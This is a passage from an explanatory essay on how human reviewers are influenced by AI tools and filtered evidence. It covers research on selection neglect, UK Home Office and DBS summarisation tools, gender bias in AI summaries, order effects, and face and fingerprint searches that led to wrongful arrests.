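| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The correct figure is about a third, so people who knew the exact rule showed little or no neglect. A general warning had almost no effect. People given only the warning were as confident as people given the rule, and their confidence grew over the ten rounds even though they saw samples with far too many red balls for any of the three urns.

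Enke's participants also knew their exact rule, but many neglected it. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that knowing the rule helps only when the inference is simple enough.

Case reviewers are usually in the same position as the people who got the vague warning. A British caseworker can learn from the Home Office's pilot that some summaries are faulty, but not which facts tend to be missing or for which claimants. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) argues that selection neglect is less likely when the data come with explicit reminders of selection. That is plausible, and the effect of Enke's hint supports it, but the hint reminded people of a rule they already knew. A notice that "this summary may be incomplete" gives the caseworker no rule to apply.

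A warning can also affect how a reviewer decides. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians assessed the causes of patients' respiratory failure with an AI system that displayed some of its predictions and withheld others. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more diagnoses. One proposed explanation is that the displayed causes came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Clinicians who knew that the system had withheld a prediction didn't decide as they would have without it.

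Professional experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) tested 182 police captains in Colombia. The captains saw the number of reported crimes in two fictitious neighbourhoods and the percentage of crimes that residents reported, and had to choose the neighbourhood with more crime. The first neighbourhood had 30 reports at a reporting rate of 19%, which implies about 158 crimes. The second had 60 reports at a rate of 40%, which implies 150. Comparing only the number of reports therefore gives the wrong answer.

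The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the raw reports pointed to the right neighbourhood, but only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, when they had to adjust for the reporting rate. Removing distracting information from the screen didn't help. Nor did advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment for them, because the captains most prone to neglect the reporting rate overrode it in more than two-thirds of the cases where the adjustment mattered. Captains who thought that reported crime gave a biased picture showed little or no neglect. This doesn't establish that teaching reviewers to distrust their data would help, because the experiment didn't assign those beliefs and the sceptical captains may have been better at the task for other reasons.

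An experiment with written arguments more closely resembles reviewing a case summary. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (*The illusion of information adequacy*, 2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments. Compared with the control group, readers of the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and readers of the case against were 32 points less likely. Yet people who read only one side rated their information as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, versus 65).

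That confidence matters because the remedy in the missing-fact example depends on the reviewer deciding to open the transcript, and someone who already feels well informed has little reason to. More encouragingly, when Gehlbach and colleagues gave some of these participants the other side's arguments, about a third changed their recommendation. First opinions persisted less than the researchers had predicted.

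### Information from outside the file

Real reviewers, however, often have more to go on than the file. A reviewer with outside information Z decides from both Y and Z, so the data-processing inequality no longer guarantees that the source material would be better.

Outside information fully restores what the file lost when

I(V; X | Y, Z) = 0,

which means that someone who already has the file and the outside information would learn nothing more about the claim's validity from the source material. A caseworker who meets the boy and asks whether soldiers ever came looking for him can recover the missing fact itself. General experience of asylum claims will rarely do that, though it may still improve the decision.

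How much extra evidence about a claimant improves the decision can depend on whether the reviewer knows about the filter. In the example with the threshold of 0.5, suppose the reviewer also meets each claimant and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Suppose too that the impression is equally reliable for both groups and that, among valid claims and among invalid ones, it is unrelated to the missing fact. When a group B file lacks the fact, a good impression raises the estimate of a reviewer who doesn't know about the filter from 0.2 to 0.37. That reviewer still rejects the claim, and the share of valid B claims rejected stays at 60%. A reviewer who knows about the filter starts at 0.4, and the same impression raises the estimate to 0.61, so this reviewer accepts the claim.

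The informed reviewer now rejects only 18% of valid claims in group B, slightly less than the 20% in group A. The repair is only partial, because the reviewer also accepts 37% of invalid claims in group B, compared with 20% in group A. Total errors in group B fall from 350 to 275, still well above the 200 that the source material would allow. The uninformed reviewer gains nothing from meeting the claimants, and would need an impression that was right more than 80% of the time to change any of these rejections.

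The calculation also assumes that the impression is independent of the file. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models cases where a person's information overlaps with the AI system's. The overlap makes the system's contribution less valuable, and a person who treats the two as independent counts the shared information twice. A caseworker who learned about Eritrea from the ministry's country notes might make this mistake with the policy search tool, which answers from the same notes. If the notes omit something, the caseworker and the tool will probably both miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

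## AI-written summaries of the evidence

In the missing-fact example, the software dropped a supporting fact half the time for one group. Real summarising tools can lose a fact at several points, and some have more of these points than others. The Home Office's asylum tool condenses one document, the interview transcript. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps Britain's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, has a tool that must first search a bundle of evidence.

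### From a bundle of documents to a summary

Cases reach the DBS as referrals, for instance from a care home that has dismissed a worker for hitting a resident. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for the AI tool that summarises these referrals. The record, quoted in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), lists the tool's three models and its automatic checks. Such tools usually work in five steps.

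1. The software converts every document into text. The DBS tool uses an Nvidia model to write captions for images. If a caption mentions a child's arm but not the bruise on it, the later steps have no trace of the bruise.
2. The software searches the text for relevant passages. A model from Amazon turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then retrieves the closest matches to a query and ignores the rest.
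3. A language model writes the summary from the retrieved passages. The DBS uses GPT OSS 120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run. The model may leave out a fact, move it to the end, or reword "he punched her" as "there was an altercation".
4. The software adds a citation to each point, so that the caseworker can open the document it came from.
5. Automatic checks compare the summary with the passages. One tests whether each statement follows logically from the evidence. Another, a grounding check, tests whether the summary adds anything that the passages don't support.

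*Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (Ministry of Justice, 2026) describes how a search of records can miss relevant entries. British probation staff record more than 40 million contacts with offenders a year. A keyword search for "smoking" could miss an entry about "cigarettes", so staff who worried about gaps searched repeatedly. In October 2025 the service introduced a search that also recognises related meanings and misspellings.

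A better search will miss less, but it may still rank an entry such as "he was outside her school again" low when the query is about abuse. The probation officer at least knew she was searching and could try another word, whereas a caseworker who opens a finished summary doesn't see the search.

### How a summary passes its checks with a page missing

Suppose a 60-page referral concerns a teaching assistant. On page 41, a colleague writes that the assistant keeps "giving Jay lifts", without mentioning that Jay is a pupil. The search ranks this passage too low to retrieve, so the language model draws only on the other pages. It writes ten true statements, each with a working citation.

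The summary passes both automatic checks because they compare it with the retrieved passages, which don't include page 41. Illingworth makes the same point about the DBS tool. The citations don't help either, because a caseworker who opens every one will read only pages the software has already selected.

Two measures from information retrieval make the gap clearer:

precision = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

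recall = important facts in the summary / important facts in the source material

If the referral contains eight important facts and the summary covers seven, its precision is 100% and its recall is 88%. Grounding checks measure something close to precision. To measure recall, someone has to read the source material and list the important facts. A second model could make the list from the whole bundle, but it might overlook page 41 for the same reason as the first. Recall also counts every fact equally, although the lifts may be the only fact that matters here.

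### The same notes about a man and a woman

A summarising model may also leave out more about some people than about others. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with real notes from a London council, in which social workers described older people's care needs. Rickman made a second version of each note with the gender changed, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became a Mr Smith of the same age and mobility.

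Rickman excluded texts that would describe a different situation after the swap, such as notes on domestic violence or a mastectomy, and dropped pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. BART and T5 dated from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 from 2024.

Because the two texts in a pair differ only in gender, a consistent difference between their summaries must come from the model. Rickman compared the summaries' tone, the number of words about topics such as health, and the use of individual words. Rickman scored tone with two sentiment programs, having discarded a third because it gave different scores to the two original texts in a pair, which meant the program itself was sensitive to gender.

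The older models showed some differences. Llama 3 showed none that were statistically significant, while Gemma differed on all three measures. The health words show the contrast:

| Words in all summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Gemma, mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3, physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Llama 3, mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 |

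Gemma used 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. These average differences are small, but a single summary could leave out a lot of detail. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had had the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was independent "despite her limitations". Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often such large differences occur.

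The summaries' main fault was omission. Rickman checked 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, of a summary using a term that was absent from the notes. Checking Gemma's summaries of women for claims unsupported by the notes would therefore have revealed little wrong. For example, the woman in hospital did have health complications.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. In a care assessment this may help the men, because worse health can justify more care. In a job application, a negative summary would hurt the applicant. Who is harmed by a difference in tone therefore depends on what the reviewer is deciding.

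Rickman did not test any care decisions. Social workers usually meet the person, which Rickman expects to weaken the first impression from the summary but not remove it entirely. The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the notes had at most 500 words, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would summarise a 50-page transcript. They also don't show that Llama 3 is unbiased in other work, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in it when it summarised Wikipedia content.

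Rickman has published the code for the test, but an agency would have to run it on its own tool and documents. Asylum interviews would need a different design, because changing a claimant's nationality changes the claim. The Home Office could keep the facts constant, vary how an interpreter phrases them, and check which facts remain in the summary.

### Changes in tone

A summary can change the tone of the evidence even when it keeps the facts. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They then used GPT-4o-mini to label every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

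The one-fifth figure is an average of eight rates, from 14.5% for one version of Llama 3 on reviews to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the same reviews. Most changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned more than 4% of texts from positive to negative or the reverse, so the average doesn't mean that a fifth of summaries mislead people. Some of the changes may also come from GPT-4o-mini labelling borderline texts inconsistently.

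The changes in tone mostly went in both directions, which looks more like random error than bias. When GPT-3.5 summarised news interviews, 14.2% of its summaries were more positive than the original and 10.6% were more negative. Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews are the clearest exception, with 23.8% more negative and 10.7% more positive. A model that changes the tone equally often in both directions overall could still favour one group of people, but Alessa and colleagues did not compare groups.

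They also found that 5.94% of summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the text than to the middle third. This may suit a product review, where people often put their main point first, but an asylum claimant may mention the worst thing that happened to her only late in the interview. The texts were much shorter than a 50-page transcript, so the result doesn't show how much a summary would lose from the end of one. One remedy they tried was to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and give each an equal share of the length. This guarantees the ending some space, but the model still determines what goes there.

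Alessa and colleagues didn't test readers. They assumed, from older research on framing, that a change of tone would affect people's decisions.

### Reading the summary first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did test readers, but on shopping decisions. The researchers asked 278 people in the United States whether they would buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then the other. They rated the product at every stage. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative, and did the same with the reviews, so the two sometimes conflicted.

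Summaries had more influence on people who read them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes had a greater effect on their judgment.

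That last result weakens one piece of evidence from the Home Office's pilot, in which no interviewee felt that the summary had influenced a decision. People may not notice the influence. The order effect is relevant to the DBS, whose tool attaches the summary when the caseworker first opens the case.

The experiment also gives some support to the view that reading the source material corrects a bad summary, since the reviews still changed people's minds when they came second. But those participants faced an open conflict, such as a summary praising a camera's autofocus and reviews complaining about it. When a summary omits a fact, the caseworker has to notice it in the transcript and recognise that it matters, without any contradiction to draw attention to it. Caseworkers also have training, a legal test to apply and a duty to give reasons, which may make them less impressionable than shoppers.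 The experiment makes an order effect in official decisions plausible, but doesn't show how large it would be.

### What the Home Office pilots measured

The Home Office tested its two asylum tools on real cases in 2024. It compared caseworkers who had a tool with others who didn't, in units it chose because they were available.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
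| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |

Caseworkers logged their own times. The summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, per transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. Its designers required caseworkers to open the full country note as well.

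Very few users gave their opinion of the summary tool. After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered a survey. The Home Office excluded the second survey, which only six people answered. In the first survey, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought that it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case it represents six of the 26 respondents, who were judging summaries that specialists had already approved.

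The Home Office concluded from its sample of decisions that the tool had neither improved nor worsened their quality, and none of the reasons given for a failed decision concerned the tool. But the pilot was too small to support that conclusion.

According to *Regular procedure*, a guide to the British asylum process, only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's own standards in 2024. Reviewers checked only some of the pilot's 429 logged cases. Even if they had checked them all and 52% had passed in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The pilot would therefore probably have missed a drop in the pass rate from 52% to 43% caused by the summaries.

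The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for bias on every characteristic. Outcomes for the most common nationality didn't differ significantly between caseworkers with and without the tool.

Even a larger pilot could not have shown how many faults caseworkers catch, because specialists withdrew the faulty 9% of summaries before caseworkers saw them. If the tool writes 1,000 summaries and 90 are faulty, caseworkers who catch nine in ten of the faults would let 9 through, and those who catch one in five would let 72 through. If specialists withdraw all 90 beforehand, neither group would let any through, and the pilot would produce the same result for both.

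To find out how often caseworkers reach a sound decision despite a faulty summary, the Home Office would have to test them on summaries with known faults. It could do this safely with closed cases. It would also have to count the results for invented facts and missing facts separately, since a caseworker who reads the transcript may spot a wrong date more easily than an omission.

### Live use since April 2026

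On 20 April 2026 a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department had not yet rolled out the summary tool, and gave the pilot's figure of 9% when an MP asked about error rates. On 28 April the same minister said in one answer that the tool had become operational on 27 April, and in another that it was ["not yet fully operational"]. Open Rights Group's rollout date of April 2026 fits the 27 April date.

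Specialists no longer screen every summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a freedom of information reply showing that they checked 203 between the rollout and the end of July. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures don't explain what happened to the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had a second review failed it.

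If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. The Home Office has not published enough about the sampling to confirm that it was random, and the two rates use different definitions of failure. The pilot counted a summary as faulty if it was inaccurate or lacked information. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts.

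Specialists also score each summary for relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score can't fail a summary, although a specialist might still fail one by calling it useless because it lacks the central fact. The 22% may therefore understate how often summaries leave out something important.

The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Illingworth estimates about 70,000 in four months from the department's average monthly caseload, which would mean that specialists checked about 0.3% of them. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 9% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers received about 6,300 faulty ones. They may have noticed other errors without reporting them, because a busy caseworker can simply work from the transcript instead,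 so the Home Office can't learn much about the tool from these reports.

The regular quality check on asylum decisions covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was accurate. An updated equality assessment might show whether the failures affect some groups more than others, and a Home Office minister said in April that the department intended to publish one once both tools were operational. In October the department also promised updated evaluations of the rollout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector was then deciding whether to inspect the tools.

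### Closing a case at triage

The DBS caseworkers who receive summaries work at triage, the first look at a referral. About 16 of them handle about 1,200 cases a month, or three to four each per working day. If they did nothing else, they would have around two hours per case. In that time they could read a short referral in full, but not a bundle of several hundred pages, which is also where they would be most tempted to rely on the summary.

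In its transparency record, the DBS lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its safeguards are training, guidance, a requirement to review the source material, management oversight and quality checks on a sample. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. But the requirement to review the source material is stronger than a general warning if managers check whether caseworkers follow it.

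Before live use, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if none of the 140 summaries had a serious omission, the true rate of serious omissions could still have been about 2%, or about 25 cases a month.

The effect of an omission depends on whether the missing evidence is for or against the person. If it is in their favour, they may get a chance to supply it later, because the DBS writes to anyone it is minded to bar, sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond. If the summary leaves out evidence of harm, the case may end at triage, and nobody writes to the child or the care home resident to ask what is missing. For discretionary cases, DBS guidance describes an initial assessment of whether there is evidence of relevant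 conduct or of a risk of harm, and only cases that meet the criteria go further.

In asylum cases, by contrast, a refused claimant can ordinarily appeal and point to the transcript, but a claimant who succeeds because the summary left out a contradiction has no reason to appeal. In both systems, the person who receives an unfavourable decision is the most likely to find the error, but only if they can see what the decision-maker relied on.

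### Police reports and police evidence

A police officer who reviews an AI-drafted report has an advantage over these caseworkers because he witnessed the event. In the United States, Axon sells Draft One, which drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer fills in the blanks the software leaves, edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate. He can remember facts that the draft omits, including things he saw but nobody said aloud. But the draft may alter what he remembers, and the prosecutor who reads the final report has no memory of the event to compare it with.

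Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such software in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, and published it in 2024 as *No Man's Hand*. The software did not make officers write reports faster. The trial measured only time, so it does not show whether the reports became more or less accurate.

Researchers would need to compare the drafts with the final reports to learn what officers correct. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep the original drafts. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer can't tell whether a sentence came from the officer or the software. A California law passed the same year requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report.

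In Britain, police officers currently have to write a summary of every file that could be relevant to an investigation. In July 2026, the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced legislation to let them use AI to review this material, along with pilots of tools that summarise digital evidence. The government hopes to extend the tools to all police forces in 2027.

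An average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents. At one minute per document, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read them, so an officer could compare only a small sample of the summaries with their sources. Software may well miss fewer things than officers working by hand. But a tool that every force uses could overlook the same kind of document in every case, while different officers tend to miss different things. The defence relies on the summaries to decide what to request. If the summary of a long message thread leaves out the one message that supports the defendant's account, his lawyer may never request the thread.

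## Face and fingerprint matches that influence later evidence

Police can use software to find a suspect as well as to summarise the evidence about one. A program can search millions of stored records for the closest match to a stranger's face recorded on camera or a fingerprint lifted from a window frame. The investigation that follows may produce more evidence against the person the program finds, but some of that evidence may only repeat the search result in another form.

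### From an image to a charge

*What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), Clare Garvie's article for the American defence lawyers' association NACDL, describes how a face search works and where it can go wrong. The steps below combine that description with what often follows in an American investigation.

1. An officer chooses a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, such as a still from a security camera. Some officers edit it first. Garvie lists cases in which they pasted another person's eyes over closed ones, or combined poor pictures of two people.
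2. The officer chooses a database, for example of booking photographs, driving licences or pictures from the internet. If the culprit isn't in it, every result will be wrong.
3. The algorithm turns the probe into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and compares it with the templates in the database. It returns a candidate list, usually with the closest match first. The list may be empty or contain hundreds of faces.
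4. An officer or analyst, here called the examiner, compares the candidates with the probe and chooses one or none.
5. A detective puts the chosen person's photograph in a lineup with about five "fillers", photographs of people the police know to be innocent, and shows it to a witness.
6. If the witness picks the suspect, the police ask a judge for an arrest warrant.
7. A prosecutor decides whether to go ahead with charges.

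The case file may eventually contain a search result, an examiner's opinion, a witness's identification and a judge's warrant. The last three all depend on the first, because the examiner and the witness both judged a face that the algorithm had selected for its resemblance to the probe, and the judge relied on what they said.

The examiner is supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but this is hard when all the candidates look like the probe. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites studies in which professional examiners made errors about 30% of the time. Practice may help. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a psychologist's presentation, reports a study in which novices had an error rate of 19%. Among professionals, the rate ranged from 24% for those who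 handled up to ten comparisons a day to 10% for those who handled more than fifty.

### Fingerprint lists in a different order

Fingerprint databases also produce candidate lists. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a print's place on the list affects trained examiners. They published the main results with two colleagues in 2012. For the study, 23 working examiners received lists for 160 fingermarks of medium or low quality as part of their normal casework. The examiners didn't know they were in a study.

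Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and most lists didn't contain the matching print. In the others, the researchers put the match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and varied its position from one examiner to the next. The examiners had to judge every candidate, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

Examiners missed about 27% of the true matches. The match's position made no significant difference overall, with an error rate of 26% at both the top and the bottom. But when examiners made a quick comparison, they were more likely to miss a match further down. They spent longest on the top candidate.

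The examiners also made 49 false identifications, concentrated in the first two places on the lists. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list. Only one could be right, so the examiner may have clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were also near the top.

Examiners may have falsely identified prints near the top because those prints looked most like the mark, rather than because of their position. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists where the true match was lower down. But a close lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match comes later, so their reply isn't conclusive. Their second experiment is better evidence because they shuffled some of the lists. False identifications again tended to be near the top, and on the ten-candidate lists they were more common after shuffling. But there were only 31 false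 identifications, too few to measure the effect of position separately in the shuffled lists.

Later accounts can overstate these results. Stewart and Kukucka write that examiners declared a match more often for the print at the top, whether or not it was a true match. But the first experiment found no such overall effect for true matches. Changing the spread of the scores beside the prints also had no clear effect on how many matches examiners missed.

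### Scores, biographies and labels

Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, ran a similar test with faces. Their 149 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates that a face search had supposedly returned. They rated each candidate's similarity to the culprit from 1 to 7, then chose the culprit or "none of them". One task showed a confidence score with each face, and the other showed a detail about the person's life. The researchers assigned the scores and details at random.

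| Information beside the face | Mean similarity | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

None of the candidates was the culprit, so the 110 people who chose a face in the score task and the 84 who chose one in the biography task were all wrong. The last column breaks down their choices.

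A high score made a face look more similar but didn't make people choose it more often. With 110 choices, the margin of error on each share is about 9 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Past convictions had a large effect on whom people chose. But the score task used white faces and the biography task used Black ones, so the difference in results doesn't show that stories influence people more than numbers do. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, so they may have relied more on the biography.

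Participants also ignored a perfect alibi, choosing the man who was in prison during the crime about as often as the man from the Coast Guard. Many may have read carelessly, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

The result for past convictions matters because some systems show examiners each candidate's criminal record. An examiner may choose a man partly because he has robbed shops before. If a detective then treats his record as a further reason to suspect him, the record counts against him twice, because it already influenced the face match.

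A simple "same" or "different" verdict from a computer can also affect what people decide about a face. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a "same" or "different" label, presented as the judgment of a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

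| Label | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same", but didn't measurably change how well they could tell faces apart. Labels from a computer and from a person had almost equal effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's.

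Dividing the first percentage in a row by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a "same" answer supports a match. The ratio is about 3.7 without a label and 2.9 with the label "same person". On these figures, an examiner's agreement with the computer is somewhat weaker evidence than the same answer from someone who hadn't seen the computer's verdict, even though it looks like confirmation in a case file.

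Real algorithms are right more often than these random labels, so following them can help. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, people did better with a face-matching system than without it, but worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people normally find easy. Poor images may increase the algorithm's influence, as masks did in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022).

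### A lineup built around a lookalike

A witness who saw the crime has information that the algorithm lacked, so a lineup can be a good test of the algorithm's result, depending on how the suspect came to be in it.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If the police have the wrong man, and suspected him for a reason unrelated to his looks, the witness picks him 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Now suppose a face search found the innocent man because he resembles the culprit, and the witness picks him 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5.

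The effect on belief in guilt follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the pick = odds before × P(pick | guilty) / P(pick | innocent).

From even odds, a ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, while a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 2, or 60%. The same correction applies whatever the starting odds.

| Belief in guilt before the lineup | After a pick, if the ratio is 6 | After a pick, if the ratio is 1.5 |
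|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 86% |

A detective who uses a ratio of 6 for a suspect found through a face search counts the resemblance twice. The resemblance made him a suspect, and it is also much of the reason the witness picked him. If an innocent lookalike is as likely as the culprit to be picked, the ratio is 1 and the lineup adds no evidence against the suspect.

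The problem comes from searching by face rather than from using a database. Fitzgerald compares the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom investigators wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The search had found a remarkably similar print, but there was no reason for Mayfield's face to resemble the bomber's, so a witness to the bombing could have provided a separate test.

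Fillers give an innocent suspect some protection, because the police know that a witness who picks one is mistaken. In field studies that Fitzgerald cites, witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time. When a witness picks the algorithm's candidate instead, the police can't tell from the lineup whether that is also a mistake. Using closer lookalikes as fillers would draw some picks away from an innocent suspect, but also some away from the culprit. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (Rouse, 2025) cites a study in which fillers from a large face database reduced correct identifications.

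### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes the investigation of an armed robbery in Detroit in early 2023. A man was robbed of his car and belongings while dropping off a woman he had met earlier that day. A woman later came back with his phone, and the detective in charge reviewed camera footage from a petrol station where the two had stopped on the way.

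The detective asked an analyst to run a face search on the woman with the phone, and the search returned a possible match to a photograph of Porcha Woodruff. A few days later the detective showed the driver six photographs, including hers, and he identified her as the woman he had picked up. About two weeks after the robbery, police came to Woodruff's home while she was getting her daughters ready for school. She was eight months pregnant. They jailed her for eleven hours, during which she had contractions, and released her on a $100,000 bond. The prosecutor dropped the case about a month later.

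The police had obtained the warrant with only the false match and the driver's identification, according to *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024), an article by a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The driver's identification had some value because he had spent time with the real passenger, but Woodruff was in the lineup because an algorithm had judged that she looked like that passenger. Her pregnancy was much better evidence of whether she was the passenger, because the driver had indicated that the passenger wasn't pregnant. The search and the lineup compared only faces, so they couldn't take the pregnancy into account.

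Sometimes the second identification adds even less. When Detroit police suspected Robert Williams of theft, they showed the lineup to a security guard who had seen the crime only on video. She had no memory of the event itself, so she was repeating the algorithm's task of comparing the footage with photographs.

Police may also think that one result covers more evidence than it does. In Fargo, North Dakota, officers investigated a woman who had used a false identity card in a series of bank thefts. A face search on the card's photograph returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), the officers wrongly believed that the software had also analysed the banks' security footage of the woman at the counter. It had compared only the photograph on the card,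 and as their former chief later pointed out, a person's photograph on a false card doesn't show that she used it.

### Counting the known arrests

In April 2026 the ACLU described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after police relied on a false face-search result, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Two years earlier Wessler had counted at least seven. The increase doesn't show that such arrests became more common, because older cases keep coming to light. Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021 and spent six months in jail.

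The count also depends on which cases qualify. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville supermarket manager, identified only as Nick, whom deputies accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. The face search correctly identified Nick as the man in pictures sent to an undercover officer, but another man had copied the pictures from the internet and sent them as his own. A judge signed the warrant and prosecutors filed charges before the case collapsed. Nick was wrongly arrested after a face search, but his case wouldn't belong in a count of false matches.

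Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. People who are wrongly arrested usually need an alibi, a lawyer and some publicity before anyone counts them. Others may never learn that the police ran a search, or may plead guilty. Francisco Arteaga pleaded guilty to a New Jersey robbery after almost four years in jail awaiting trial, although he said he had been with relatives. His plea doesn't settle whether the match was right, so his case can't safely be counted as either a correct match or a wrong one.

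The number of arrests that followed a search is also unknown. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million for American police, but many searches don't lead to an arrest. Dividing fourteen by a million would compare an incomplete count of arrests with a partial count of searches.

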